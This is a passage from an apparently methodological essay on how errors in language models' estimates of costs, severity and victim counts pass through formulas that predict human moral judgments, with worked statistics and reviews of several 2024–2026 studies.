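These shifts don't show which input changed, if any did. A story about a foul smell might raise a model's estimate of the harm, change how much weight it gives to harm, or make it more likely to pick answer B. A combination rule fixes the weights, so only a change in the estimates would affect its output, which is a reason to expect inputs to be steadier than verdicts. But a dollar estimate can change by a factor of three when a yes-or-no verdict would stay the same.

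Few studies seem to have directly tested whether rewording a question changes the estimates used as inputs. The clearest result is still the one for airstrikes, where GPT-3.5 gave death tolls about a third lower when asked in the attacker's language. It would be easy to ask for the cost of the windows with and without a story about a picnic, or with Hank proud in one version and ashamed in another, since neither change should affect the cost.

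### Small edits that change the facts

A model's ratings can also change too little when a scenario's meaning changes. Schröder and colleagues altered a word or two in each of 30 moral scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. They asked 374 people and several models to rate either the original or the altered version from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical).

| Edit | People | GPT-4o-mini |
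|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly *neighbour* → an elderly *mosquito* | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free *wrongfully* → *rightfully* convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

Across all 30 scenarios, people's average ratings moved by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The correlation between ratings of the original and edited versions was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o-mini. The edits changed the scenarios' meaning, so 0.99 is not the excellent result it would have been for harmless paraphrases.

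The prompt included a warning that strange wording was not a mistake, which makes it less reasonable for a model to treat "shave" as a typing error for "shame", though some of the edits do look like typing errors. "Rightfully convicted" doesn't look like one. A stronger objection is that GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024. Llama 3.1 70B's answers moved more, by 1.18 points, and current models may well detect all of these edits.

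Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more natural changes. In dilemmas where someone could break a moral rule, they spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Most of the models' average shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule, about the same as people's average shifts of 8 points for benefits, 11 for suffering and 12 for family.

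The models' judgments did not clearly shift on the same dilemmas as people's. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rank correlation between its shifts and people's was 0.40 for benefits, 0.20 for suffering and 0.09 for family. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model can match people's judgments of the original dilemmas without matching how those judgments change.

But the low correlations are weak evidence for this. The survey had 132 participants and 20 dilemmas, and each participant saw one version of every dilemma. If the participants were evenly divided, about 33 people judged each version, and the standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma could be as high as 12 points, which is as large as the average shift. Even a model that reproduced people's true shifts exactly would therefore correlate poorly with the measured ones.

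The family edit, which changes the hostages from strangers to relatives, tests whether moral judgment affects a model's input estimates. The change may matter a great deal morally, but it doesn't alter the number of hostages or their chance of dying. If those two estimates rose, the model's moral judgment would be affecting them, and the combination rule would count the family tie twice.

### Asking the same question again

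Repeating a question word for word is the easiest test of consistency, and current models do well on it. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) examined VERA-MH, an automated test of how chatbots treat users at risk of suicide. Four models and a group of clinicians labelled 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot guided the user to human care. The labels were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". Because they concern potential harm, these labels are closer to input estimates than most moral ratings are.

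The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected measure that Doshi also used.

| Model | Agreement with itself over five runs | Agreement with the clinicians' consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.77 |

Agreement was 0.78 among the four models and 0.77 among the clinicians. By this measure, a model agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as clinicians agreed with each other. Everyone filled in the same form with 30 specific items, which probably raised agreement.

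The labels agreed closely between runs but still contained many errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 77% of the cases that the clinicians' consensus labelled as having high potential for harm, while GPT-5.2, which was slightly less consistent between runs, found 85%. Because Sonnet's labels hardly changed between runs, it must have missed mostly the same cases each time. Taking the most common label from five runs would recover few of them, just as averaging thirty answers to a Fermi question barely helped. A second model would be a better check, since agreement was noticeably lower between models than between runs.

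Researchers can make the variation between runs disappear almost entirely by setting the temperature to zero. A model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

As the temperature T approaches zero, the token with the highest score gets a probability close to 1, however small its lead. Suppose each price is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 a model estimates the cost of the windows as $500 with a probability of 45%, $1,000 with 35%, and $5,000 with 20%. At a temperature of zero, it answers $500 every time. If the windows actually cost $2,000, that answer is a quarter of the actual cost, and the researcher no longer sees that the model gave $5,000 a 20% probability at a temperature of 1.

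Setting the temperature to zero can make rewording a bigger problem. Suppose a new wording changes the probabilities to 38%, 42% and 20%. The average of many sampled answers, taken on the logarithmic scale, rises from about $1,010 to $1,060, but the answer at temperature zero rises from $500 to $1,000. This may have happened in the negation study. When Elkins and Chun repeated part of it at a temperature of zero, sensitivity to the wording did not fall, and on an older version of their measure it rose.

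It therefore makes sense to sample several answers at a normal temperature, at least for some vignettes, to see how close the alternatives are.

### From 0–5 to 0–100

Changing the response scale is another kind of rewording. A harm that gets a 3 on a scale from 0 to 5 should get a 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models and 12 graduate students rate the same items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, with fractions allowed. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation. Unlike ordinary correlation, it falls when one set of ratings is consistently higher than another.

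The models rated moral scenarios very consistently across the three scales. After conversion to a common range, a model's ratings agreed at an average of 0.96, compared with 0.95 for toxic language but only 0.74 for the quality of chatbot answers, where one small model, Mistral 7B, scored 0.48. The effect of the scale seems to depend on how clear the question is. Ratings for "How severe is this burn?" should change less with the scale than ratings for "How bad is this outcome?", though Li and colleagues did not test questions like these.

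Agreement between the models and people on 25 of the moral scenarios varied a little more:

| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.891 | 9.5% |
| 0–10 | 0.843 | 10.5% |
| 0–100 | 0.857 | 9.7% |

The 0–5 scale gave the best results for moral scenarios and over all tasks combined, though Li and colleagues caution that the best scale can differ from task to task. The evidence for it on moral scenarios is thin, because the average difference changes by at most one percentage point between scales and there were only 25 scenarios. The 0–10 scale's weaker results may also be due to the human raters. Over all tasks, agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 scale to 0.84 on the 0–10 scale, while agreement among the six women stayed at 0.93. The models' agreement with the men also fell much more than their agreement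 with the women.

Whole-number answers round away small harms, as they do small probabilities, especially on a 0–5 scale. Even a 0–100 scale can't record that one harm is 500 times as great as another unless the model uses decimals, because the largest ratio between two nonzero whole-number ratings is 100.

### How ratings grow with the amount

That limit would matter less if models used the whole scale, but when they rate one item at a time, they often don't. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked nine chat models how they would feel about winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12, from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They fitted a power curve to the ratings:

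rating = β · x^ρ

Here x is the amount in pounds and β is the rating for £1. The exponent ρ determines how quickly the rating grows with the amount. If ρ is 1, doubling the amount doubles the rating. If ρ is close to 0, the rating hardly depends on the amount.

When each sum appeared in its own prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest exponent and rated all winnings almost the same. A standard estimate for people, based on their choices between gambles, is 0.88.

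Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the sums under two other conditions. In the "memory" condition, each prompt included the model's earlier answers. In joint evaluation, a single prompt listed all the sums and the model rated the whole list. The exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56 with memory and between 0.87 and 0.98 with joint evaluation. The fitted curves for Kimi K2.5's winnings give a good idea of the difference:

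| Condition | Exponent | Rating for £0.20 | Rating for £12 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.20 | 13 | 30 | 2.3 |
| With memory | 0.56 | 4 | 44 | 10 |
| All together | 0.96 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The larger sum is 60 times the smaller one, so only the joint ratings come close to the true ratio. If one amount were 1,000 times another, the ratings would differ by a factor of about 4 with an exponent of 0.2 (1,000^0.2) and about 500 with an exponent of 0.9. These figures extrapolate far beyond the sums in the study, and ratings that differ by a factor of 500 would not fit on the scale without decimals.

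The same thing happened when Marks and Vollberg described the outcomes as percentage changes in a share price. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for single ratings, 0.52 to 0.68 with memory and 0.98 to 0.99 for joint ratings.

Joint evaluation also changes the format, because the model returns a bare list of numbers, and that alone might encourage it to spread them out. The memory condition is better evidence that comparison matters, since it raised the exponents while keeping the one-at-a-time format. GPT-5 nano's results call for further caution because the quality checks for out-of-range answers and for ratings that merely repeated the amount (a 12 for £12) flagged a noticeable number of answers only in its joint condition. Copying the amount produces an exponent of exactly 1 without any judgment. The main conclusions held after the flagged answers were removed, and Kimi's results don't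 have this problem.

The models could distinguish between the amounts. When choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, five of the nine took the gamble at least 94% of the time if it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time if it was worth less. A model can therefore treat £12 as far more than £0.20 in a choice and still give the two similar ratings. The models may have done better on choices because a choice always involves a comparison.

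In single ratings, eight of the nine models generally rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about 50, the top rating, but losses of the same size at only about −26. In joint ratings, this difference vanished for GPT-5 nano and reversed for Kimi. A formula that subtracts a victim's loss from another person's gain would be skewed towards the gain if it used single ratings like Gemini's.

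These results are about how a model says it would feel about small sums of money. Applying them to harms that other people suffer is an inference, and nobody has shown that ratings of injuries or deaths follow the same curve. But the likely cause is that a model rating a single item has nothing to compare it with, and this is also true when the item is a harm to someone else.

If single harm ratings flatten out like this, a combination rule can easily compress them a second time. Levine and colleagues raised dollar amounts to the power 0.25 because people's judgments respond weakly to large sums. Applying the same step to ratings that already have an exponent of 0.2 would give an effective exponent of 0.05, so a thousandfold difference in harm would shrink to a factor of 1.4. It is safer to ask for a quantity with a real unit, such as dollars or days in hospital, and apply the compression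 only in the formula.

### People and large numbers of victims

People are also known to be insensitive to large numbers, but the findings vary, so a model with a flat curve is not necessarily responding as people do. In 1997, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues described "psychophysical numbing", in which saving a given number of lives seems less valuable when more lives are at risk. Västfjäll and colleagues later found that positive feelings towards people in need, measured by self-report and facial muscle activity, can start to decline when a second person is added.

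Donations show a similar pattern. *From Statistics to Individuals* (2026), a paper on data graphics, reviews this research and reports that people give more to one identified victim than to a group of identified victims. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding statistics to one victim's story lowered donations almost to the level that statistics alone produced.

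In some of these experiments, compassion falls as the number of victims grows. A power curve with a positive exponent, even one as low as 0.2, always rises, so it cannot reproduce this. Feelings and donations also differ from judgments of how bad something is. Somebody may feel less for a thousand flood victims than for one child and still say, correctly, that the flood is worse.

How sensitive the estimates should be to the number of people affected depends on which input the formula uses. If it uses the number itself, the estimate should be as accurate as possible, even if people would respond to that number weakly, because the combination rule can include an exponent to account for this. If the formula instead uses a single rating of total harm, the rating should reflect human insensitivity to numbers, with an exponent that fits human ratings of the same vignettes. A model's own exponent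 would match that one only by chance. Any compression in the model's head counts would be an additional source of error.

### When the numbers are in a picture

The format of a vignette can also affect how much a model's choices depend on the number of people affected. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models dilemmas in which an action would save some people and kill others. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost ranged from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemma was described in text, Llama 3.2 90B's probability of acting rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the ratio increased. When the model received the same dilemma as an image with the description written inside it, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 at every ratio.

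LLaVA 34B almost never acted when given the text and almost always acted when given the image, whatever the ratio. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model was more consistent than the 8-billion-parameter one.

All six models could transcribe the text in the images almost perfectly, so they had not misread the numbers. Extra detail was not the cause either, because the models' answers were mostly close to those for plain text when they first described the image in words and then decided from that description. Yang and colleagues ran everything at a temperature of zero, so random variation does not explain the flat curves.

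These are decisions, so they don't show how many deaths the models would have estimated if asked. The models would probably have answered correctly, since their transcriptions were good. This is an argument for using a formula, which necessarily uses the number once a model has extracted it. If a vignette is a picture, a researcher could have the model write out the scene first and take the estimates from the written version.

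### What joint rating depends on

Rating harms together would probably fix the worst of the flattening, because a scratched door and a demolished house in the same list obviously call for very different numbers. Similarly, Hsee and colleagues found in the 1990s that people make better use of features that are hard to judge in isolation when they can compare options side by side.

The drawback is that every rating then depends on the rest of the list. In Kimi K2.5's joint ratings, £12 got a 50, the top of the scale, apparently because it was the largest sum on the list. If the list had gone up to £1,200 and the model had scaled its ratings in the same way, £12 would have got 0.5. The ratios within each list would be right, but the same £12 would count a hundred times as much in the first list as in the second.

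A model's harm ratings could shift with the other items in the list without anyone noticing. Suppose a model rates the broken windows alongside a painted mailbox and a painted door, and gives the windows 9 out of 10. In a list that includes the demolished house, it might give them a 2. A researcher who fitted the weights of a combination rule to ratings from the first list, then applied them to ratings from the second, would predict far too much tolerance for breaking windows.

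One remedy is to put the same few reference harms in every list, including one very mild and one very severe, so that the range of severity stays fixed. The model can then rate a new vignette in a separate prompt, alongside the reference harms. This should keep the overall level of the ratings roughly stable, although the order of the items and the choice of reference harms could still affect it.

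Rating items jointly also changes the effect of sampling noise. When each item has its own prompt, a stray answer affects only that item. A joint prompt returns all the ratings in one reply, and Marks and Vollberg found that the 30 runs of each model produced a small number of different slopes. All the ratings in one run may therefore be much higher than in another, while the ratios between items stay almost the same. This doesn't matter for ranking harms, but if the formula weighs the ratings against a sum of money, the researcher needs several runs to find out how much the overall level of the ratings varies.

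If the people whose judgments the formula should predict each read only one vignette, they could not compare it with others. Joint ratings may then predict their judgments less well, even if the ratings describe the harms more accurately.

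## How errors in the estimates pass through the combination rule

A tenfold error in one input can reverse a predicted judgment or leave it almost unchanged. The effect depends on the formula and on whether the other inputs contain the same error.

### Errors near the tipping point

The Hank rule turns the gap between the stranger's offer and the cost of the damage into a predicted share of people who accept the act. With the same illustrative constants as before (β = 1, γ = 0.001) and an offer of $1,000, the prediction falls from 0.62 to 0.12 if a model estimates the damage at $3,000 instead of $500. With an offer of $100,000, the same error has no visible effect, because the prediction is almost exactly 1 for both estimates.

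The derivative of the rule gives the effect of a small error:

dp/d(comp) = −γβ·p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25, when the prediction p is 0.5, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With the same constants, overestimating the damage by $100 lowers a prediction of 0.5 by 2.5 percentage points, a prediction of 0.95 by 0.5 points, and a prediction of 0.999 by 0.01 points. Errors therefore matter most when the prediction is near 0.5, and a test set made up mostly of cases with predictions near 0 or 1 can make a poor estimator look good.

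The scale of the inputs determines which errors change the prediction most. When repair costs are entered in dollars, a tenfold overestimate of a $20 repair adds only $180 and moves the prediction by at most 0.045. A 10% overestimate of a $50,000 repair adds $5,000, which can move the prediction from 0.92 to 0.08. On the logarithmic scale used in Levine and colleagues' 2024 regression, the tenfold error moves the prediction more.

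Random errors also distort the average prediction, even when they average zero. Suppose the quantity γ(offer − β·comp) is 2, which gives a prediction of 0.88. An error of +2 raises the prediction to 0.98, and an error of −2 lowers it to 0.50. The loss is almost four times the gain, because the curve is already flattening out near the top. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation s, a good approximation is:

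average prediction ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−x / √(1 + πs²/8)))

Noise moves average predictions towards one half. With x = 2 and s = 2, the average prediction is about 0.78 instead of 0.88, and by symmetry, a prediction of 0.12 rises to about 0.22. A noisy estimator therefore makes people seem more divided than they are.

If the noise comes from repeated sampling, researchers can avoid most of this distortion by averaging the cost estimates before applying the formula, instead of applying it to each answer and averaging the predictions. Neither method helps with item-level error.

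### Multiplying probability, severity and number

Another common rule multiplies its inputs:

expected harm = probability × severity × number of people

As in a Fermi estimate, the errors add when measured in orders of magnitude. Suppose their standard deviations are 0.2 for probability, 0.5 for severity and 0.5 for the number of people. These values are invented, but many of the Fermi estimates by small models had much larger errors.

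| How the errors are related | Calculation | Total error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | √(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.5²) | 0.73 | 5 |
| Moving together | 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.2 | 16 |

Errors in the three estimates could easily be correlated. A model that treats a contaminated well like a notorious disaster may overestimate the chance of illness, its severity, and the number of people who drink the water.

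Improving the probability estimate, which is the most accurate input, hardly helps. If the errors are independent, a perfect probability estimate would lower the typical error from a factor of 5.4 to 5.1. Halving the error in severity would lower it to 3.9.

Multiplication also inflates averages. If the total error is normally distributed on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.73, half the products are too low and half are too high. But a product ten times too high exceeds the true value by 900%, while one ten times too low falls short by only 90%, so the average product is about four times the true value. A formula that adds up the expected harms of many effects will therefore tend to overstate the total, even if its estimates have no bias in orders of magnitude.

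### Comparing two actions

Suppose one act truly causes ten times as much expected harm as another, and each estimate has the error of 0.73 from the example above. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of:

SD of the difference = σ·√(2(1 − ρ))

If the errors in the two acts' estimates are independent, the standard deviation of their difference is 1.04, and the less harmful act looks worse about 17% of the time. If the errors correlate at 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 0.46, and the order reverses only about 2% of the time.

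The shared part of the error cancels when two acts are compared, because it multiplies both estimates by the same factor. If a model overestimates every harm tenfold, an act that is ten times worse than another still looks ten times worse. The shared part does not cancel when an estimate is compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a system refuses any request whose expected harm is above a set limit, and a request's true harm is a tenth of that limit. With an error of 0.73, the system would wrongly refuse about 9% of such requests, and a shared tenfold overestimate would raise the estimates for all of them to the limit.

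A comparison involves two errors instead of the one in a threshold test, so it isn't always safer. In these examples, it is safer only when the correlation between the two errors is above 0.5.

Two estimates from the same model always share its overall bias, but they share item-level error only to the extent that the acts are alike. A mistake about the size of a town would affect the estimates for two ways of contaminating its well, whereas the estimates for a broken window and a public humiliation would have few errors in common. The prices that Cedro and colleagues inferred show how badly errors can fail to cancel. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price was higher than GPT-4o's for an hour's wait but far lower for an electric shock, so at least one of the two models must have made very different errors on the two discomforts.

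The Hank rule is closer to a threshold than to a comparison of estimates, because the vignette states the offer and only the cost is estimated. The offer therefore has no error that could cancel the error in the cost. Even if a model had to estimate both, subtraction would cancel less of a shared error than division would. If the true offer is $1,000, the true cost is $500, and a model overestimates both tenfold, the difference grows from $500 to $5,000. Its sign is still right, but the prediction rises from 0.62 to 0.99.

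### Weights fitted to noisy estimates

Researchers often don't know in advance how much weight people give to each input. They collect human judgments of many vignettes and use regression to find the weights that best predict those judgments. Kwon and colleagues did this for the cannonballing vignettes, which had no established formula.

If an estimate contains random error, its fitted weight shrinks towards zero. In a regression with one input x, whose error e is unrelated to x and to the human judgments:

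fitted weight = true weight × λ, where λ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(e))

The factor λ is the reliability ratio. If the true severities have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude and the errors have a standard deviation of half an order, λ is 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8. If the errors vary as much as the severities do, λ is 0.5. The weight shrinks because very high estimates are high partly because of error, and people's judgments don't depend on that error.

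When the rule combines several inputs, error in one can shift some of its fitted weight to another. Suppose people give severity and the number of victims an equal true weight of 1, and the two inputs correlate at 0.5. If the model estimates the number of victims perfectly but its severity error varies as much as true severity does, the fitted weights are 0.43 for severity and 1.29 for numbers. A psychologist would conclude that people care three times as much about numbers as about severity, when the two inputs differ only in how accurately the model measured them.

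The shrunken weights are still the best ones for predicting new judgments from the same noisy estimates. Problems arise if a researcher interprets them as a description of human values, or uses weights fitted in one setting in another. For example, a formula with weights fitted to careful human ratings will respond too strongly to a model's noisier estimates.

Labels cause the same problem, and a high accuracy score can hide it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 vignettes involve severe harm. People accept the act in 20% of severe cases and 70% of the others, a gap of 50 points. A model labels 90% of each group correctly:

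| Model's label | Truly severe | Truly not severe | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 90 | 45% |
| Not severe | 10 | 810 | 69% |

The gap between the labelled groups is only 24 points, so a model that is 90% accurate has halved the apparent effect of severity. Egami and Shin (2026) explain in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* that accuracy alone can't rule out such bias, because it depends on which cases the model gets wrong and how those cases relate to the outcome, neither of which an accuracy score measures.

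Errors that follow a pattern can also create an effect or exaggerate one. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives an example in which a language model replaces human respondents and errs slightly in favor of one political group and equally against the other. The errors average to zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by the full gap between the two errors. Similarly, if a model rated harms to one religious group 0.3 points too high and harms to another 0.3 points too low, the estimated difference between them would be off by 0.6 points.

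### What refitting can absorb

Some distortions do not affect the predictions if a researcher refits the weights to the model's own estimates. If every severity rating is two points too high, an ordinary regression lowers its constant term to compensate. If every rating is twice as large as it should be, the regression halves the weight on severity.

The Hank rule can correct for fewer kinds of error because it has no constant term. Halving β corrects for cost estimates that are always twice the true cost, but no change to β corrects for estimates that are always $200 too high. Even when halving β works, the fitted value can be misleading. If people demand twice the repair cost because of hurt feelings, β should be 2. A model that doubles every cost would bring the fitted β down to 1, which wrongly implies that hurt feelings had no effect.

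Refitting the weights also corrects for compression, as long as the compression is linear on the logarithmic scale. With the illustrative slope of −0.3 for head counts, a tenfold difference in the true number produces only a fivefold difference in the estimates. A regression on the logarithm of the count would compensate by raising the weight by about 43%. The product rule can't do this because it fixes every exponent at 1.

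No set of weights can correct errors that vary from item to item. If a model's cost estimates are ten times too high for windows but correct for doors, lowering the weight on cost reduces the error for windows but introduces one for doors. Changing the weights cannot fix ties either. InstructGPT gave the same cost for the broken windows and the demolished house, so cost contributes equally to both judgments whatever its weight.

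### Why repeated answers correct too little

If researchers know λ, they can divide the shrunken weight by it to recover the true weight. A standard way to estimate λ is to measure everything twice. If the errors in the two measurements are independent and equally large, the correlation between the measurements equals λ.

Two answers from the same model fail this condition because both contain its item-level error. In the Fermi data, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906 across questions, and those of answers from different models at 0.591. Suppose a harm estimate has errors like these, that the errors vary as much as the true values, and that the true weight is 1. The fitted weight is then 0.5, and the correction gives:

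| Second measurement | Correlation with the first | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, asked again | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Different model | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Source with independent errors | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Asking the same model again makes an estimate that is 50% reliable look 95% reliable, and recovers almost none of the lost weight. Asking a different model helps only a little more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that better models won't solve this, since errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

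In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), Zhang and Martinez show that a model's repeated judgments can mislead when treated as independent. Seven open models judged 250 answers to reasoning questions, ten times each under three prompts. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ten judgments were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. A standard statistical model that assumes independence underestimated the total error rate in all 42 settings. Its 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers never contained the rate calculated from human labels.

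Zhang and Martinez then added a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgments. This raised the share of intervals that contained the true value to 90% on the balanced set. The judgments were about whether an answer matched a reference, and such judgments are much more clear-cut than judgments of harm.

In *When Predictions Become Regressors*, Canen and Enamorado (2026) propose a correction that needs no human labels. They split the source material at random, measure the same thing on each part, and use one measurement to correct the other. When they reanalysed speeches in the German parliament, most of the estimated effects of gendered language grew by 50% to 100%. However, they assume that the model's average answer is the quantity of interest, so the method corrects for noise but not for mistakes the model makes every time. It is also harder to use on a four-sentence vignette,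 which has little text to split.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) illustrates the risk of choosing two similar models. Espinal Maya (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 score how much AI could help with each of 18,796 work tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 score a fifth of them again. Assuming independent errors, Espinal Maya calculated a reliability ratio of 0.88. Using one model's scores to correct the other's raised the weight in a wage regression from 0.080 to 0.100. (Dividing 0.080 by 0.88 gives only 0.091, so the two calculations agree only roughly.)

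On the 114 tasks that GPT-4o-mini also scored, the two Claude models' scores correlated at 0.77, while Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's correlated at 0.41. Espinal Maya concludes that models from the same family are preferable for this correction because they agree more. This seems backwards, since the extra agreement may well come from shared errors, which make the correction too small.

Egami and Shin account for shared errors more fully. Their method combines labels from at least three sources and allows a text to be hard for all of them, provided that measured features of the text capture the difficulty. Each model's remaining error must be independent of the others'. Their statistical tests can reveal some violations of this assumption, but a mistake that every model makes for the same unmeasured reason can still bias the result.

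### Counting the victims twice

A severity estimate can already include the number of victims. If a model is asked how severe the harm is when a factory poisons 1,000 people, it may well rate the disaster as a whole instead of one person's illness. Multiplying that rating by 1,000 counts the victims twice.

Suppose the severity estimate grows with the number of victims N as N^k. The product rule then gives:

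probability × (severity per person × N^k) × N = probability × severity per person × N^(1 + k)

If 1,000 people rather than 10 face the same illness with the same probability, the harm should be 100 times as great. The calculated harm is instead about 400 times as great if k is 0.3, and 10,000 times as great if k is 1. This error grows with the number of victims, so subtracting a constant won't remove it.

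A regression on logarithms with free weights would correct the predictions by lowering the weight on the number of victims from 1 to 1 − k. If k is 0.3, people would seem to give that number a weight of only 0.7. A researcher could mistake this for psychophysical numbing, an insensitivity to large numbers of victims, when the cause is the wording of the severity question.

The easiest remedy is to ask the language model how bad the harm is for one affected person. A researcher can then check whether the answer changes when the vignette mentions 1,000 victims instead of 10. The answer shouldn't change unless the larger number makes each person's situation worse, for example because the hospital is full.

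### Mapping estimates onto human ratings

The most direct correction is to have people rate a random sample of the vignettes, fit a line that predicts their ratings from the model's, and apply that line to the remaining vignettes. If the model's harm ratings are two points too high, the line lowers them by two points.

This helps with fitted weights, although the errors on individual items remain. If λ is 0.5 and the model's estimates have the right average, the line moves every estimate halfway towards that average. Using these less spread-out estimates in the regression doubles the fitted weight, which restores the true one. The method assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to people's moral judgments once the true severity is known, and that the sample resembles the other vignettes.

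Individual estimates improve much less. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, averaging thirty answers and then applying a line fitted to other questions reduced error by a median of 4.3% relative to a single answer, compared with 1.5% for averaging alone. The largest reduction was 12.9%, for Llama 3.1 8B. The line gives two vignettes with the same estimate the same correction, even if one estimate is too high and the other too low.

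Collecting the human ratings takes the most effort. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) reports that people can rate features of about 1,000 words an hour, but a vignette takes much longer to read than a word. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends that experts label 5% to 10% of the texts. For a moral formula, the raters should instead come from the people whose judgments the formula has to predict, because an expert's repair estimate may be more accurate than theirs but less useful for predicting their judgments. GPT-4's estimates had this drawback in Kwon and colleagues' study.

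A random sample can also contain too few of the errors that matter. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a study of job postings, found that an AI labeller missed 55% of the postings in a category that made up 13% of the data. A random sample of 250 postings would contain only about 18 of these misses. Having people check more of the vignettes where a miss is likely would help, as long as the researcher records each vignette's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

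### Carrying the uncertainty through the formula

Correcting for overall bias still leaves errors in individual estimates, but a researcher can show how much these errors affect the result. Researchers usually draw thousands of plausible values for each input, run the formula on each set of values, and report the spread of the results.

Suppose the estimated cost of Hank's damage is $500, with an error of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The middle 90% of plausible costs then runs from about $75 to $3,300. With an offer of $1,000, the Hank rule's predictions fall from 0.72 to 0.09 across this range, so the single prediction of 0.62 from the $500 estimate is far too precise. With an offer of $100,000, every sampled cost gives a prediction of almost 1.

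The simulation must take its spread from errors measured against reference values. The spread of a model's repeated answers reflects only sampling noise, so using it would make the range much too narrow. The simulation must also draw inputs with correlated errors jointly. Otherwise, it would give the factor of 5 from the product example instead of the correct factor of 16.

A model can also express uncertainty about a label by giving each option a probability. Suppose it gives "mild" 45%, "moderate" 35% and "severe" 20%, and the formula codes them as 1, 10 and 100. Keeping only the most likely label gives a severity of 1, but the probability-weighted average is about 24. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the full set of probabilities can make regressions that combine model and human labels noticeably more efficient. The probabilities still need to be checked against human labels,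 since a model may give "severe" 20% in cases where people almost never choose it.

Disagreement among people differs from error in the model. If respondents have different costs in mind, some will accept an act that others reject, and the prediction should include that spread. But if the researcher fitted γ to group judgments using average costs, γ already reflects the disagreement, and adding the spread again would pull the predictions too far towards one half.

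### Sensitivity analysis

A simpler check is to calculate how wrong an input must be to change the verdict. With a cost of $500 and an offer of $1,000, the Hank rule crosses 0.5 when the cost reaches $1,000, so a twofold error in the cost estimate is enough. With an offer of $100,000, the estimate would have to be off by a factor of 200. If the model is typically off by a factor of five, its errors could change the first verdict but are unlikely to change the second.

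Varying one input at a time takes only some arithmetic, but it can miss the combined effect of errors that occur together. If an act's expected harm is a tenth of the limit, tripling any one of its three inputs leaves it below the limit, but tripling all three raises it to 2.7 times the limit.

Researchers can apply the same idea to fitted weights by adding noise to the model's estimates, measuring how the weights shrink, and extrapolating back to zero noise. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used this method to check a regression that relied on language models' ratings of interview answers. A few predictors lost statistical significance, but relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest. The extrapolation starts from an estimate of how noisy the ratings already are, so it corrects too little if that estimate leaves out item-level error.

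Rerunning an analysis with another model or prompt is also worthwhile. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) found in *Large Language Models* that such choices could change the size, sign and statistical significance of regression coefficients in applications to finance and politics. Conflicting results are a clear warning, but agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right because different models share so many errors. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that researchers need a human-labelled validation sample.

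### Equal weights

When fitted weights are unreliable, a researcher can combine the predictors without fitting weights. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes argued that a simple sum of standardized predictors often works about as well as a regression, if the researcher has chosen sensible predictors and knows whether each should raise or lower the prediction.

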